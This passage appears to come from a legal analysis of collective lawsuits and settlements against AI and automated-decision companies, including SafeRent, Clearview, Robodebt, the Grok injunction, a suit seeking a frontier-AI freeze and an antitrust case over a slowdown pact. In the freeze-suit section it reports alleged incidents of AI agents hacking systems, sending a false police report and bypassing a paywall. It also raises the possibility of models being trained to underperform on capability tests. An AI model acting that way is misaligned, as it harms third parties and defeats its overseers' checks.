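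The proposal would also have helped claimants prove causation. If the developer had breached the AI Act by training the model on poor data, and this had probably affected the applicant's score, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the rejection. She would still have had to prove that the rejection caused her loss. The proposal was therefore more modest than the Product Liability Directive, under which claimants don't have to prove fault. The proposal's withdrawal matters most to people who suffer no physical injury, including most of those harmed by scoring systems.

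### When a company's silence counts against it

Some of these people can rely on older rules about the burden of proof. On 31 December 2020, a court in Bologna ruled on the system that the food delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders in Italy. Riders with the best statistics could choose their working hours first each week, and the others picked from what was left. The ranking depended on how reliably riders turned up for booked sessions and how often they worked at the busiest times.

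Three trade unions argued that the system discriminated against riders who went on strike. A rider who stayed away to join a strike, or cancelled too late, could fall in the ranking just like one who simply did not turn up. Italian law lets a union sue over collective discrimination even if it cannot identify individual victims. Once the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove there was none.

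Deliveroo did not explain or prove how its algorithm calculated the rankings. The judge said this made a deeper examination impossible and counted it against Deliveroo, so the unions won without seeing the code. The judge also noted that the company made exceptions for some accidents and for technical faults, so it evidently could have made them for strikes. A system can discriminate by treating all reasons for absence alike. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling, although the company had already stopped using the system.

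The Court of Justice took this approach in *Danfoss* (1989), a case about a Danish employer whose female workers earned almost 7% less than the men on average, under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The court held that the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning suits an opaque scoring model if the claimant can first show a difference in outcomes between groups. A black-box test or pooled data from volunteers may show that difference.

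Outside discrimination law, German courts sometimes require a company to explain facts that only it can know, and accept the claimant's version if it does not. The Federal Court of Justice applied this rule against Volkswagen in 2020, when the company did not explain what its managers had known about the software that cheated in emissions tests. But the rule requires only an explanation, which the claimant may be unable to check. Meta gave one in the Cologne case over its AI training, and the judges believed it.

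### Can claimants see the AI Act's technical files?

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical files describing each system's design, training data, accuracy, known risks and test results. Providers must keep the files for ten years and show them to the authorities on request. These duties will apply to most such systems from December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models already have to keep similar documentation for the Commission's AI Office, although developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

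The Act gives claimants no right to see any of this. Asking a regulator for its copy will rarely help, because regulators must protect trade secrets and source code. Claimants also cannot inspect a company's systems, although some regulators can. However, the Act does not prevent a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy under the Representative Actions Directive or the Product Liability Directive.

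The files that the AI Act requires could make court orders to produce documents much easier to get. German courts expect claimants to say which document they are asking for, and the AI Act lists what the file must include, so an association could ask for "the test reports on accuracy for applicants over 50" without having seen any internal document. A company would also find it hard to argue that producing a file it must keep ready for regulators is an excessive burden.

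Missing records might also help a claimant. Under an example in the Product Liability Directive's preamble, a court presumes a product is defective if it lacks the legally required means to record its operation and that requirement was meant to prevent the injury in question. Logs may disappear much sooner than design documents, because the AI Act generally requires providers to keep logs for only six months. Someone who discovers a year later that an algorithm rejected them may find that the record of their own case has been deleted, even though the design documents still exist.

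### Evidence that the public never sees

Protective orders give claimants access to companies' secrets but also keep those secrets from the public. The publishers' sanctions motion against OpenAI contains testimony about what the company could search and when, but the central passages are redacted, so readers can see the accusation but can't judge whether it is true. The publishers' brief of 23 October 2026 against OpenAI and Microsoft is also public only in redacted form, with the full version under seal, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

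US courts presume that the public may see documents on which they base a decision. That presumption is much weaker for material that the parties exchange but never file, which is far more extensive. If a lawyer finds evidence in this material of a danger to other users, a protective order may forbid the lawyer to warn them or to give the evidence to a regulator. European court files are often closed to outsiders, so the public may learn only what judges include in a published ruling.

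Settlements can keep evidence secret permanently. The approval process makes the terms of a class settlement public, but most adults can settle individual claims privately. Chatbot injury suits are usually individual, so the most serious cases are often the easiest to settle in secret. In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits over harm to teenagers without disclosing the terms. The alleged danger was already public from the complaints, but any internal evidence of what the companies knew would have come out later in the case.

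Such secrecy can leave people in danger, as it did with General Motors' faulty ignition switches, which could turn off a car's engine and disable its airbags while it was moving. The family of Brooke Melton, who died in a crash in 2010, sued GM, and an engineer working for them discovered that the company had changed the switch in later cars without changing the part number. Regulators had missed this. GM settled with the family confidentially in September 2013 and did not begin its recall until February 2014, so drivers of the affected cars did not know about the discovery for five months. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted 124 claims for deaths, most of which had happened before the settlement.

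Since 1990, Florida law has barred courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard and has made agreements that conceal one unenforceable. A similar rule for AI cases could keep source code and users' conversations sealed while releasing test results that reveal a continuing danger. However, companies would have less reason to settle early if a settlement could not keep the danger secret, so some injured people might wait longer for compensation.

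## Do court orders and settlements change how AI systems behave?

A claimant may win in court, or settle on good terms, without changing the AI system. The facial recognition company Clearview AI stopped serving private businesses after a civil liberties group sued it, one of the few changes outsiders can confirm. The tenant-screening company SafeRent promised to stop scoring some applicants, but no one seems to have published a check of whether it did. Australia had already stopped sending unlawful automated debt notices when it paid compensation for them.

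### What a court can order

A ban requires a company to stop a practice but usually leaves it to decide how. Landgericht Köln, for example, forbade Snap to use three screens but did not say what should replace them. A duty to change or delete something is more specific. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated book files, though not the models it had trained. A remedy that consists only of money may leave the system unchanged.

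Monitoring means that someone checks afterwards whether the company has kept its promises. This matters more for AI than for most products because a company can change a model's behaviour with an update that nobody outside the company notices.

### Banning a statement that a model can rephrase

On 6 August 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user of the social network X with a list of German organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The reply included Campact, a campaigning association, and stated that much of Campact's money came from the federal budget. Campact denies receiving any state money. It learned of the claim only because Grok's reply was public, according to *Campact v. XAI*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

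Landgericht Hamburg's *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025* (2025) granted Campact an interim injunction against xAI. The court held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on its account. xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing to show that Grok's claim was true. The order quotes the post, underlines the forbidden parts and bans xAI from spreading them "as happened" in that reply. Campact sued over its own reputation, so this was not a representative action, but an association suing for consumers would face the same problem with enforcement.

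A newspaper can comply with such an order by deleting a sentence, but because a language model writes each answer anew, it may repeat the falsehood in different words, for example by telling the next user that taxpayers keep Campact afloat.

German courts apply the "core theory" (*Kerntheorie*), under which a ban also covers rewording and other variations that leave the core of the unlawful conduct unchanged. The Hamburg judges read the post as a claim that Campact receives state funding, so the sentence about taxpayers would almost certainly breach the order. A false claim that Campact takes money from a political party probably would not, and Campact would have to go back to court. The theory has this limit because a fine is a penalty, and a court may not punish conduct it has not yet judged. The order also doesn't cover claims about the four other organisations in Grok's post.

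Claimants can reduce the uncertainty by asking for a ban on the meaning of a statement rather than its exact wording. Landgericht München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), the judgment on Google's AI search summaries, lists forbidden claims in general terms, for example that one of the publishers commits fraud or is known for it. But the court still tied the ban to the summaries it had seen.

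A company that breaks an order is fined only if the claimant discovers the breach, proves it and asks the court to impose the fine, which goes to the state. The company must also have been at fault, though carelessness is enough. If a rephrased falsehood got past a filter, xAI could argue that it had taken every reasonable precaution, and the court would have to examine how well xAI had tested the filter.

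A filter is the quickest way to comply. It can block any answer that links Campact to public money, but it may miss unusual wording or block the correct answer that no such link exists. Retraining can correct the model itself, but it takes longer, cannot guarantee that the falsehood never returns, and may have to be repeated for the next version. Withdrawing the feature is the only complete solution, and few companies will do that over one sentence. The cosmetic clinic in Recklinghausen switched its chatbot off and then added a filter, but its chatbot covered far fewer subjects than Grok.

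heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Grok answered correctly when a journalist asked it, soon after the order, whether taxes fund Campact. One correct answer proves little. It would take 29 in a row to rule out, with 95% confidence, that Grok still gave the false answer one time in ten. Grok also told the journalist that it adjusts its answers to comply with the law, but a chatbot's description of itself is not evidence of what xAI changed. The injunction was provisional, and no fine or final judgment appears to have become public.

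### SafeRent: no score for tenants with vouchers

A settlement can address a system's design more precisely than a ban on one output can. SafeRent sells landlords a score for each applicant, with a recommendation to accept or decline. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, who used public housing vouchers in Massachusetts, sued in May 2022. They alleged that the score ignored the vouchers and so discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants. Their law firm, Cohen Milstein, says public authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to landlords.

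SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $2.275 million, and a federal judge approved the deal on 20 November 2024. Louis, Douglas and SafeRent's *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) sets aside $1.175 million for the tenants, minus administrative costs and up to $10,000 for each of the two claimants. The remaining $1.1 million is for the lawyers.

SafeRent must also change its reports for five years. Landlords who use its model for affordable housing get the applicant's underlying records but no score or recommendation. Landlords who use its other models get a score only if they certify that the applicant has no voucher. SafeRent can introduce a new score for voucher holders only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organisation that both sides accept, finds it valid for them. The settlement text does not limit these changes to Massachusetts, although only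 applicants there could claim money.

The provisions for checking compliance are weaker. SafeRent itself certifies to the claimants' lawyers that it has made the changes, and the outside organisation is involved only if somebody wants to use another tenant score. SafeRent does not have to investigate whether a landlord's certificate is true. It is also allowed to pass on an ordinary credit score from another company, which also ignores vouchers, so a landlord could reject the same applicant because of that score.

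The five years had to begin within twelve months of signing, so the promises expire by about March 2030. Cohen Milstein, whose lawyers negotiated the deal, predicted that it would set a precedent for the tenant-screening industry, but there is no clear evidence that a competitor has followed.

### Clearview: a share of the company instead of an order

Clearview collects photographs from public websites and uses AI to measure the faces in them. A customer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of that person. After *The New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several groups of individuals sued it separately.

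The ACLU's case ended in May 2022 with a permanent order that bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with Illinois's biometric privacy law. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out. Since May 2022 or earlier, it has served only government agencies and their contractors, according to *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court. The ACLU's suit therefore restricted who can use the database, but government agencies can still search it for people who never agreed to be included.

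The class action sought money that Clearview did not have, so the parties agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company if it was sold or listed on a stock exchange. At the company's estimated value of $225 million in January 2024, the stake was worth about $52 million. A retired judge, acting as "settlement master", could also sell the stake or, until 30 September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since March 2025, when the trial court approved the deal. The master could inspect the company's books to protect the payment, but the deal put no new limits on how Clearview used people's faces, so nobody would supervise that use.

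Two class members objected that their compensation would grow with the business they wanted to stop. A coalition of states supported them and asked for at least a nationwide opt-out (Bloomberg Law, *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States*, 2025). The appeal court found nothing inherently wrong with paying the class this way or with the lack of an injunction. Pressing for more could have bankrupted Clearview, and the ACLU's order already covered the strongest claims for an injunction.

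On 13 July 2026 the appeal court overturned the approval because of how the deal divided the money. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get one share. All eight original class representatives had also refused the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four new ones, which the judges called a potential "red flag". The case is back in the trial court, and the class has no approved settlement.

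Clearview has since extended its opt-out programme to other states, including California and Virginia, but the appeal court attributes this to new state privacy laws. The class action has so far changed Clearview's practices less than the ACLU's suit or state legislation has.

### Robodebt: two settlements for one scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI, but it shows how courts deal with an automated system that wrongs hundreds of thousands of people. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government took people's income from tax records and spread it evenly across fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then claimed benefits in the second half, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. Anyone who could not explain the difference between this average and the income they had reported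 received a debt notice.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million of this. The class action began on 19 November 2019, the month the scheme ended. Deanna Amato won an individual test case against the scheme that same month, so the scheme's end cannot be attributed to the class action alone.

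In June 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, then published thousands of documents about the scheme, many of which the claimants had never seen. The documents supported a much more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2024 two group members applied to appeal against the settlement, and the government agreed to negotiate.

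The court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. The government must pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the first settlement:

- A$475 million in compensation. Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending on their category, and an individual assessment. An assessment can bring up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, plus other losses. People who became mentally ill after a debt notice contributed to the death of somebody close to them can also claim.
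- A$13.5 million for the claimants' legal costs.
- Up to A$60 million for distributing the money.

SBS reports that about 125,000 people registered. Services Australia expects fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). Individually assessed payments should begin only in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

Gordon Legal, the claimants' law firm, distributes the money. It must report on progress and costs every quarter to the government and a costs assessor, and must report to the court when costs reach 80% of the estimate. None of the terms the judge describes limits how the government may automate welfare decisions in future, but the Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation.

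### Do settlements pay lawyers and buy silence?

The SafeRent settlement supports the complaint that class actions mainly benefit lawyers. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts awarded the tenants' lawyers $1,077,547.68 in fees and $22,452.32 in costs. The total was the agreed maximum of $1.1 million, or 48% of what SafeRent paid. Any part of that sum the judge had refused would have gone to the tenants, so the fees reduced their compensation.

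The National Law Review reports that the trial judge in the Clearview case called fee awards of 30% to 40% common in long and complex cases. The lawyers would have been paid only when the class was. Large deductions also occur outside AI cases. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court approves $12m funder commission in franchisee settlement* (2026) reports that members of another Australian class kept about 44% of their payout after deductions.

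The lawyers usually reply that the percentage leaves out the value of changes to the system. This is a fair point about SafeRent, where the same fee would have been less than 9% of a fund ten times as large. But nobody has put a price on the changes, and they are worth little if SafeRent does not carry them out.

Legal costs were only 2.5% of the second Robodebt settlement, and the main dispute was over how much to pay the litigation funder, Omni Bridgeway. It had spent or owed about A$5.9 million and asked for A$71.25 million, or 15% of the compensation. The judge found this excessive and allowed A$35 million, about six times what the funder had spent or owed. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that Omni Bridgeway is challenging the reduction.

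The judge accepted that probably no other funder would have taken the case, and that without a funder the victims might have received nothing beyond the first settlement. So a high commission may have been a good bargain for them. Cutting it may not help them much, because the judge expected the fund to cover almost all claims in full anyway, and any money left over returns to the government.

The complaint that settlements leave questions unanswered is harder to rebut. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) dismissed the claims permanently, so the court never ruled on whether the score discriminated. The tenants' lawyers also said they did not intend to seek other clients to sue SafeRent. In the Robodebt case, the first settlement ended the lawsuit before the most damaging documents came out, and only a public inquiry revealed them.

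Defenders of settlements can answer that a trial takes years, may end in defeat and, as with Clearview, may bankrupt the defendant before it pays anyone. Class settlements are also easier to challenge than private ones, and two ordinary class members overturned the Clearview deal.

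## Can these suits stop AI dangers that have not yet caused injury?

The tenants whom SafeRent scored and the Australians who received Robodebt notices sued over harm that had already happened. Waiting for harm would be too late for the worst dangers people associate with AI, such as a model that helps someone spread a deadly virus. Two lawsuits from the autumn of 2026 ask courts to act earlier. In one, four nonprofit groups want a California judge to stop five companies from building more capable AI. The other was brought by four subscribers who want a federal judge to stop four companies from agreeing to build it more slowly.

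### The request for a freeze

Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the orders they want would bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its best one on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable models. The companies could keep selling their existing models.

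The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices the groups call unlawful, including building AI that improves itself, developing superintelligence, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

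Hacking is a crime in California, but no state law plainly forbids companies from building superintelligence. The groups therefore also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the public. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. The accusation closely follows the definition of a nuisance in California's Civil Code. Private parties can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it harmed them in some special way, but the groups may hope that the unfair competition law exempts them from this requirement.

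The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cite the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face and news reports of four other incidents. OpenAI's agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database. Anthropic's models allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia.

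The groups also quote the companies' leaders. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A court can use a company's statements as evidence against it. But lawyers draft warnings to investors partly to protect the company from shareholders' lawsuits, so they tend to include even remote dangers.

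Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny found no ruling by 13 November. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to answer a complaint after they receive it.

### Diverted resources as an injury

To meet the unfair competition law's requirement of lost money or property, the four groups say they had to take resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from each company's models.

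*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) supports this argument well. The health insurer Aetna had discouraged doctors in its network from referring patients to providers outside it. The association, which represents doctors, spent at least 200 hours of staff time investigating the policy and advising doctors about it. California's Supreme Court held that an organisation loses money or property when it pays staff to counter a practice that threatens a mission it already had. The cost of preparing or bringing the lawsuit does not count.

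The groups must therefore show that these companies' conduct led them to do other work. EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable shifted resources from other work to address AI risks. The Alliance for Secure AI may find this harder to show, because AI safety is its regular work and the companies can argue that it diverted nothing. One claimant with standing is normally enough for the case to proceed. But Aetna had applied a specific policy to identifiable doctors, whereas these groups are responding partly to a catastrophe that may never happen. A court could count the resources spent dealing with AI hacking but not those spent campaigning against superintelligence.

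Federal courts would probably dismiss the groups' suits for lack of standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the rules on an abortion drug, arguing that they had standing because they had spent money on studies, petitions and public education. The US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose something. It distinguished *Havens Realty*, where a company's lies had disrupted a housing group's counselling service. A group that helps libraries recover from cyberattacks might have standing under *Havens*, but a campaign group probably would not.

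The danger itself may not give anyone standing in a federal court either. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the Supreme Court said that a risk of future harm can justify an injunction if the harm is imminent and substantial, but that the risk alone cannot justify damages. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that their speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing. The collider's physicists had published studies that found no danger. The nonprofits are in a stronger position because the people building AI have described the danger themselves.

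California's courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. If the companies moved the case to a federal court and showed that the groups lacked standing there, the federal judge would have to send it back to San Francisco.

### Is Europe more open to preventive suits?

A qualified entity in the European Union can get an injunction without proving a loss, so it would not need the argument about diverted resources. It must still point to a breach, and no EU law forbids a company from building a more capable model. An association could ask a court to enforce the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, but the developer would object that these duties do not specifically protect consumers. An association with standing can also lose, as Verbraucherzentrale NRW did when it tried to stop Meta's AI training before it began.

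Dutch foundations can go further, because they can sue in the general interest and rely on a company's ordinary duty of care. In 2021 the environmental group Milieudefensie persuaded a court in The Hague to order the oil company Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. The judges agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but did not see enough scientific basis for imposing a particular percentage on one company. They also thought that if Shell sold less fuel, other companies would sell it instead. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

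Both objections would come up in a Dutch suit against an AI developer. A judge would have to decide what level of capability is too high, and whether a limit on one developer would achieve anything while its rivals carried on.

### Would a freeze prevent the harm?

The coalition's evidence does not fit its proposed order very well. The incidents involved existing models, which the order would leave in use. The groups answer that today's systems are the least capable the companies will ever have, so worse incidents will follow. That is plausible, but they must then prove a trend rather than rely on the incidents alone. They must also prove a case against each defendant, and the four incidents after Hugging Face concern only OpenAI and Anthropic.

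Amodei's 25% estimate is also far from proof about any one model. Suppose, for illustration, that it covers ten years and that five companies each release two major models a year, all equally risky. Each of the 100 models would then carry a risk of 1 − 0.75^(1/100), or about 0.29%. A judge who asks whether the next model will probably cause a catastrophe would have to answer no. Yet few people would board an aircraft with a one-in-350 chance of crashing, and the kind of catastrophe Amodei means would be far worse than a crash.

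American judges have occasionally acted on a danger that nobody could prove to be likely. Reserve Mining, an iron-ore company in Minnesota, dumped about 67,000 tons of waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior every day. The lake supplied drinking water. In April 1974 a federal judge ordered the company to stop at once, but an appeal court suspended the order two days later. In 1975 the appeal court held that the fibres gave reasonable grounds for medical concern, although nobody had shown that they would probably make anyone ill. It let the plant stay open and gave the company a reasonable time to find another way to dispose of the waste. The dumping ended in 1980.

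The nonprofits could cite the Reserve Mining case in support of precautions, but it helps them less with a freeze. The judges knew that the company should put its waste on land instead. If the coalition is right that no reliable method exists for controlling AI systems, a court cannot simply order the companies to adopt one. A freeze on five American companies would also leave foreign developers free to continue, the same problem that troubled the judges in the Shell case.

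### Could a judge run a freeze?

A company must be able to tell what an injunction forbids, and "more capable" is hard to define. A new model may write better code than the old one but give worse medical advice. A company could also improve an existing model with better tools, or run many copies of it together, without training a new one. The judge could name a set of tests and a maximum score for each, but companies could then train models to do badly on those tests. Someone would also have to check what the companies build in private.

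Courts have supervised complicated technology before. After the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a 2002 judgment created a committee of three technical experts who could inspect the company's source code, and the supervision lasted until 2011. But Microsoft had agreed to the terms, and the government had the staff to help enforce them. The nonprofits would have to rely on court-appointed experts, probably paid by the companies.

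A court order may also come too late. A claimant who wants a provisional injunction in California must normally provide security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The German federation vzbv had to offer €20,000 to enforce its orders against Snap. A judge could set the security for a freeze on five of the largest AI developers in the billions, which no nonprofit could provide. A permanent injunction requires no such security, but it comes only after a trial, and by then the companies may have released several more generations of models.

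The companies are also likely to invoke freedom of speech. US courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, and they are especially hostile to orders that forbid speech in advance. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. The free speech argument is probably strongest against a ban on releasing a model that answers questions. It is much weaker against a ban on letting AI systems run research by themselves, and it does not protect an agent that breaks into a database.

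Deference to the legislature may be the most serious obstacle. California judges can decline an unfair competition case if it would draw them into complex economic policy, and few policy questions are larger than whether to freeze frontier AI. Congress has not regulated the technology, and Swenson reports that President Trump has so far encouraged companies to police themselves on safety. The companies can also cite a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. They can argue that the legislature considered the danger and chose transparency instead of a ban. The groups have a fair answer in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), where California's Supreme Court held that failing to prohibit something is different from permitting it.

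Florida's attorney general has asked for a more modest order, which would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm that ChatGPT has allegedly already done, such as encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves. The state requested the order in September, and Bot Mutiny described the motion as still pending in November. OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would resume only with additional safeguards. The incidents with its agents may have influenced that decision more than the motion did.

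A judge could administer Florida's request more easily, because it is simpler to check whether an outside reviewer has examined a model than whether the model is too capable. Delaying a technology until someone has assessed it also has an American precedent. In 1984 a campaign group, the Foundation on Economic Trends, persuaded a federal judge to block an outdoor test of genetically modified bacteria because a government agency had not properly studied the environmental effects. An appeal court upheld the block the following year, and the researchers ran the test in 1987. Because a federal law required the agency to assess the bacteria first, the group did not have to prove that they were dangerous. A law requiring a safety assessment before each large training run would let AI claimants sue on similar grounds.

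### Subscribers who object to a slowdown

Several of the companies' leaders say that they want to slow down too, but that competition stops any of them from doing so alone. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, now the company behind Grok, on 18 September 2026 because the companies had allegedly agreed to slow down together. Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026) and Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) set out the sequence of events in the complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*:

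- **July 2026:** Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A working group of company representatives began to meet regularly.
- **12 September:** Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for industry-wide coordination. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it the right path.
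- **14 September:** Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption from antitrust law.
- **15 September:** OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price-fixing. The subscribers argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly has a similar effect, because customers pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have given them. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". If a $20 subscription is worth only $18 because of the agreement, the overcharge is $2 a month. Antitrust law triples the damages, so ten million such subscribers could claim $720 million for one year.

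Antitrust authorities have used similar theories before. In 1969 the US government accused the main American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements made the public less safe, whereas the AI companies say theirs would make it safer. Stan notes that the subscribers do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

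Good intentions may not be a defence, however. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An AI company that defends a joint slowdown by saying the race is too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

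The subscribers' case has weaknesses too. Publicly agreeing with an essay is different from making a commitment, and the claim against SpaceXAI looks especially weak because the July statement and the confirmed cooperation involved only the other three companies. The subscribers will struggle to prove how good the models would have been without the agreement. According to Levine, they concede in their complaint that the effect has not yet shown up in any product, since development takes months. OpenAI's terms may also require its subscribers to go to arbitration.

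Plaintiffs who have not yet suffered a loss will find it much harder to seek damages than an injunction, because US antitrust law expressly allows private parties to sue over a "threatened" loss. A subscriber who may lose $2 a month could therefore get into federal court more easily than a group that fears a catastrophe. The companies' first responses were due in mid-October, and the initial case conference is set for 23 December 2026. No court had certified a class by early October.

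The nonprofits' suit relies heavily on executives' public warnings about the end of the world, and the subscribers' suit relies heavily on their public support for a joint slowdown. Company lawyers may well advise executives to say less about both, which would leave the public with less information about the risks.

### What can rival developers still agree on?

*Buist* threatens only some forms of cooperation on safety. Each company may still slow down on its own. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to that. Sharing information about security flaws or designing common safety tests carries a fairly low antitrust risk if the companies remain free to decide what to build and when to release it. Agreeing to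 cap capability or to pause carries a much higher risk. The risk from common safety tests is somewhere between the two if the companies also agree not to release a model that fails them.

The companies could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but subscribers could still sue even if the department said it would not. Each company that joins an unlawful agreement can be liable for the losses of all the companies' customers. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, and the subscribers cite this as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials cannot legalise such an agreement merely by approving of it, so government encouragement is not a substitute for a waiver. The White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September 2026 calls for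 outside safety checks, but EconoTimes reports that it sets no mandatory timeline or sanction. It therefore gives little protection to companies that want to go further and agree on a slower pace.

A court order in the nonprofits' case would avoid this problem, because a company that obeys a judge is not conspiring with its rivals. A settlement might not avoid it, because the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that a settlement between two drug companies could violate antitrust law if it kept a cheaper drug off the market. If the five AI companies settled with the nonprofits by all promising to stop at the same level of capability, their subscribers could challenge that promise as another agreement to slow down.

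## Do collective suits give warning earlier than regulators?

A lawsuit can draw attention to a danger while others still have time to act, even if no court ever freezes AI development. In the United States, a mother whose son had killed himself sued over a companion chatbot almost eleven months before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questioned the companies that make such products. Her suit is the best example of an early warning from a private claimant. But public authorities acted first over the sexualised images made with Grok, Snapchat's chatbot and the break-in at Hugging Face.

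### How to judge a warning

Lead time is the interval between the first public lawsuit about a harm and the first formal step by a regulator. It is negative if the regulator acted first. Prosecutors and attorneys general count as regulators here because they also act for the public. A formal step can be a notice, an order, an investigation or a lawsuit, but not a minister's statement condemning the harm.

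Early warning is of little use if most harms never surface, so coverage, the share of harms that do surface, matters as well as lead time. A third measure is the number of false alarms, meaning warnings about products that turn out to be safe and lawful. Lawyers who sued over every rumour would give early warning of many harms but would also raise a great many false alarms. A fourth measure is how much the public learns, since parents can't act on a warning that stays in a regulator's files.

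### What theory predicts

The economist Steven Shavell asked in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when the threat of lawsuits is enough to make companies careful. Liability works better when a company knows more about its risks than a regulator does. It also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts need to act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is thinly spread or hard to trace.

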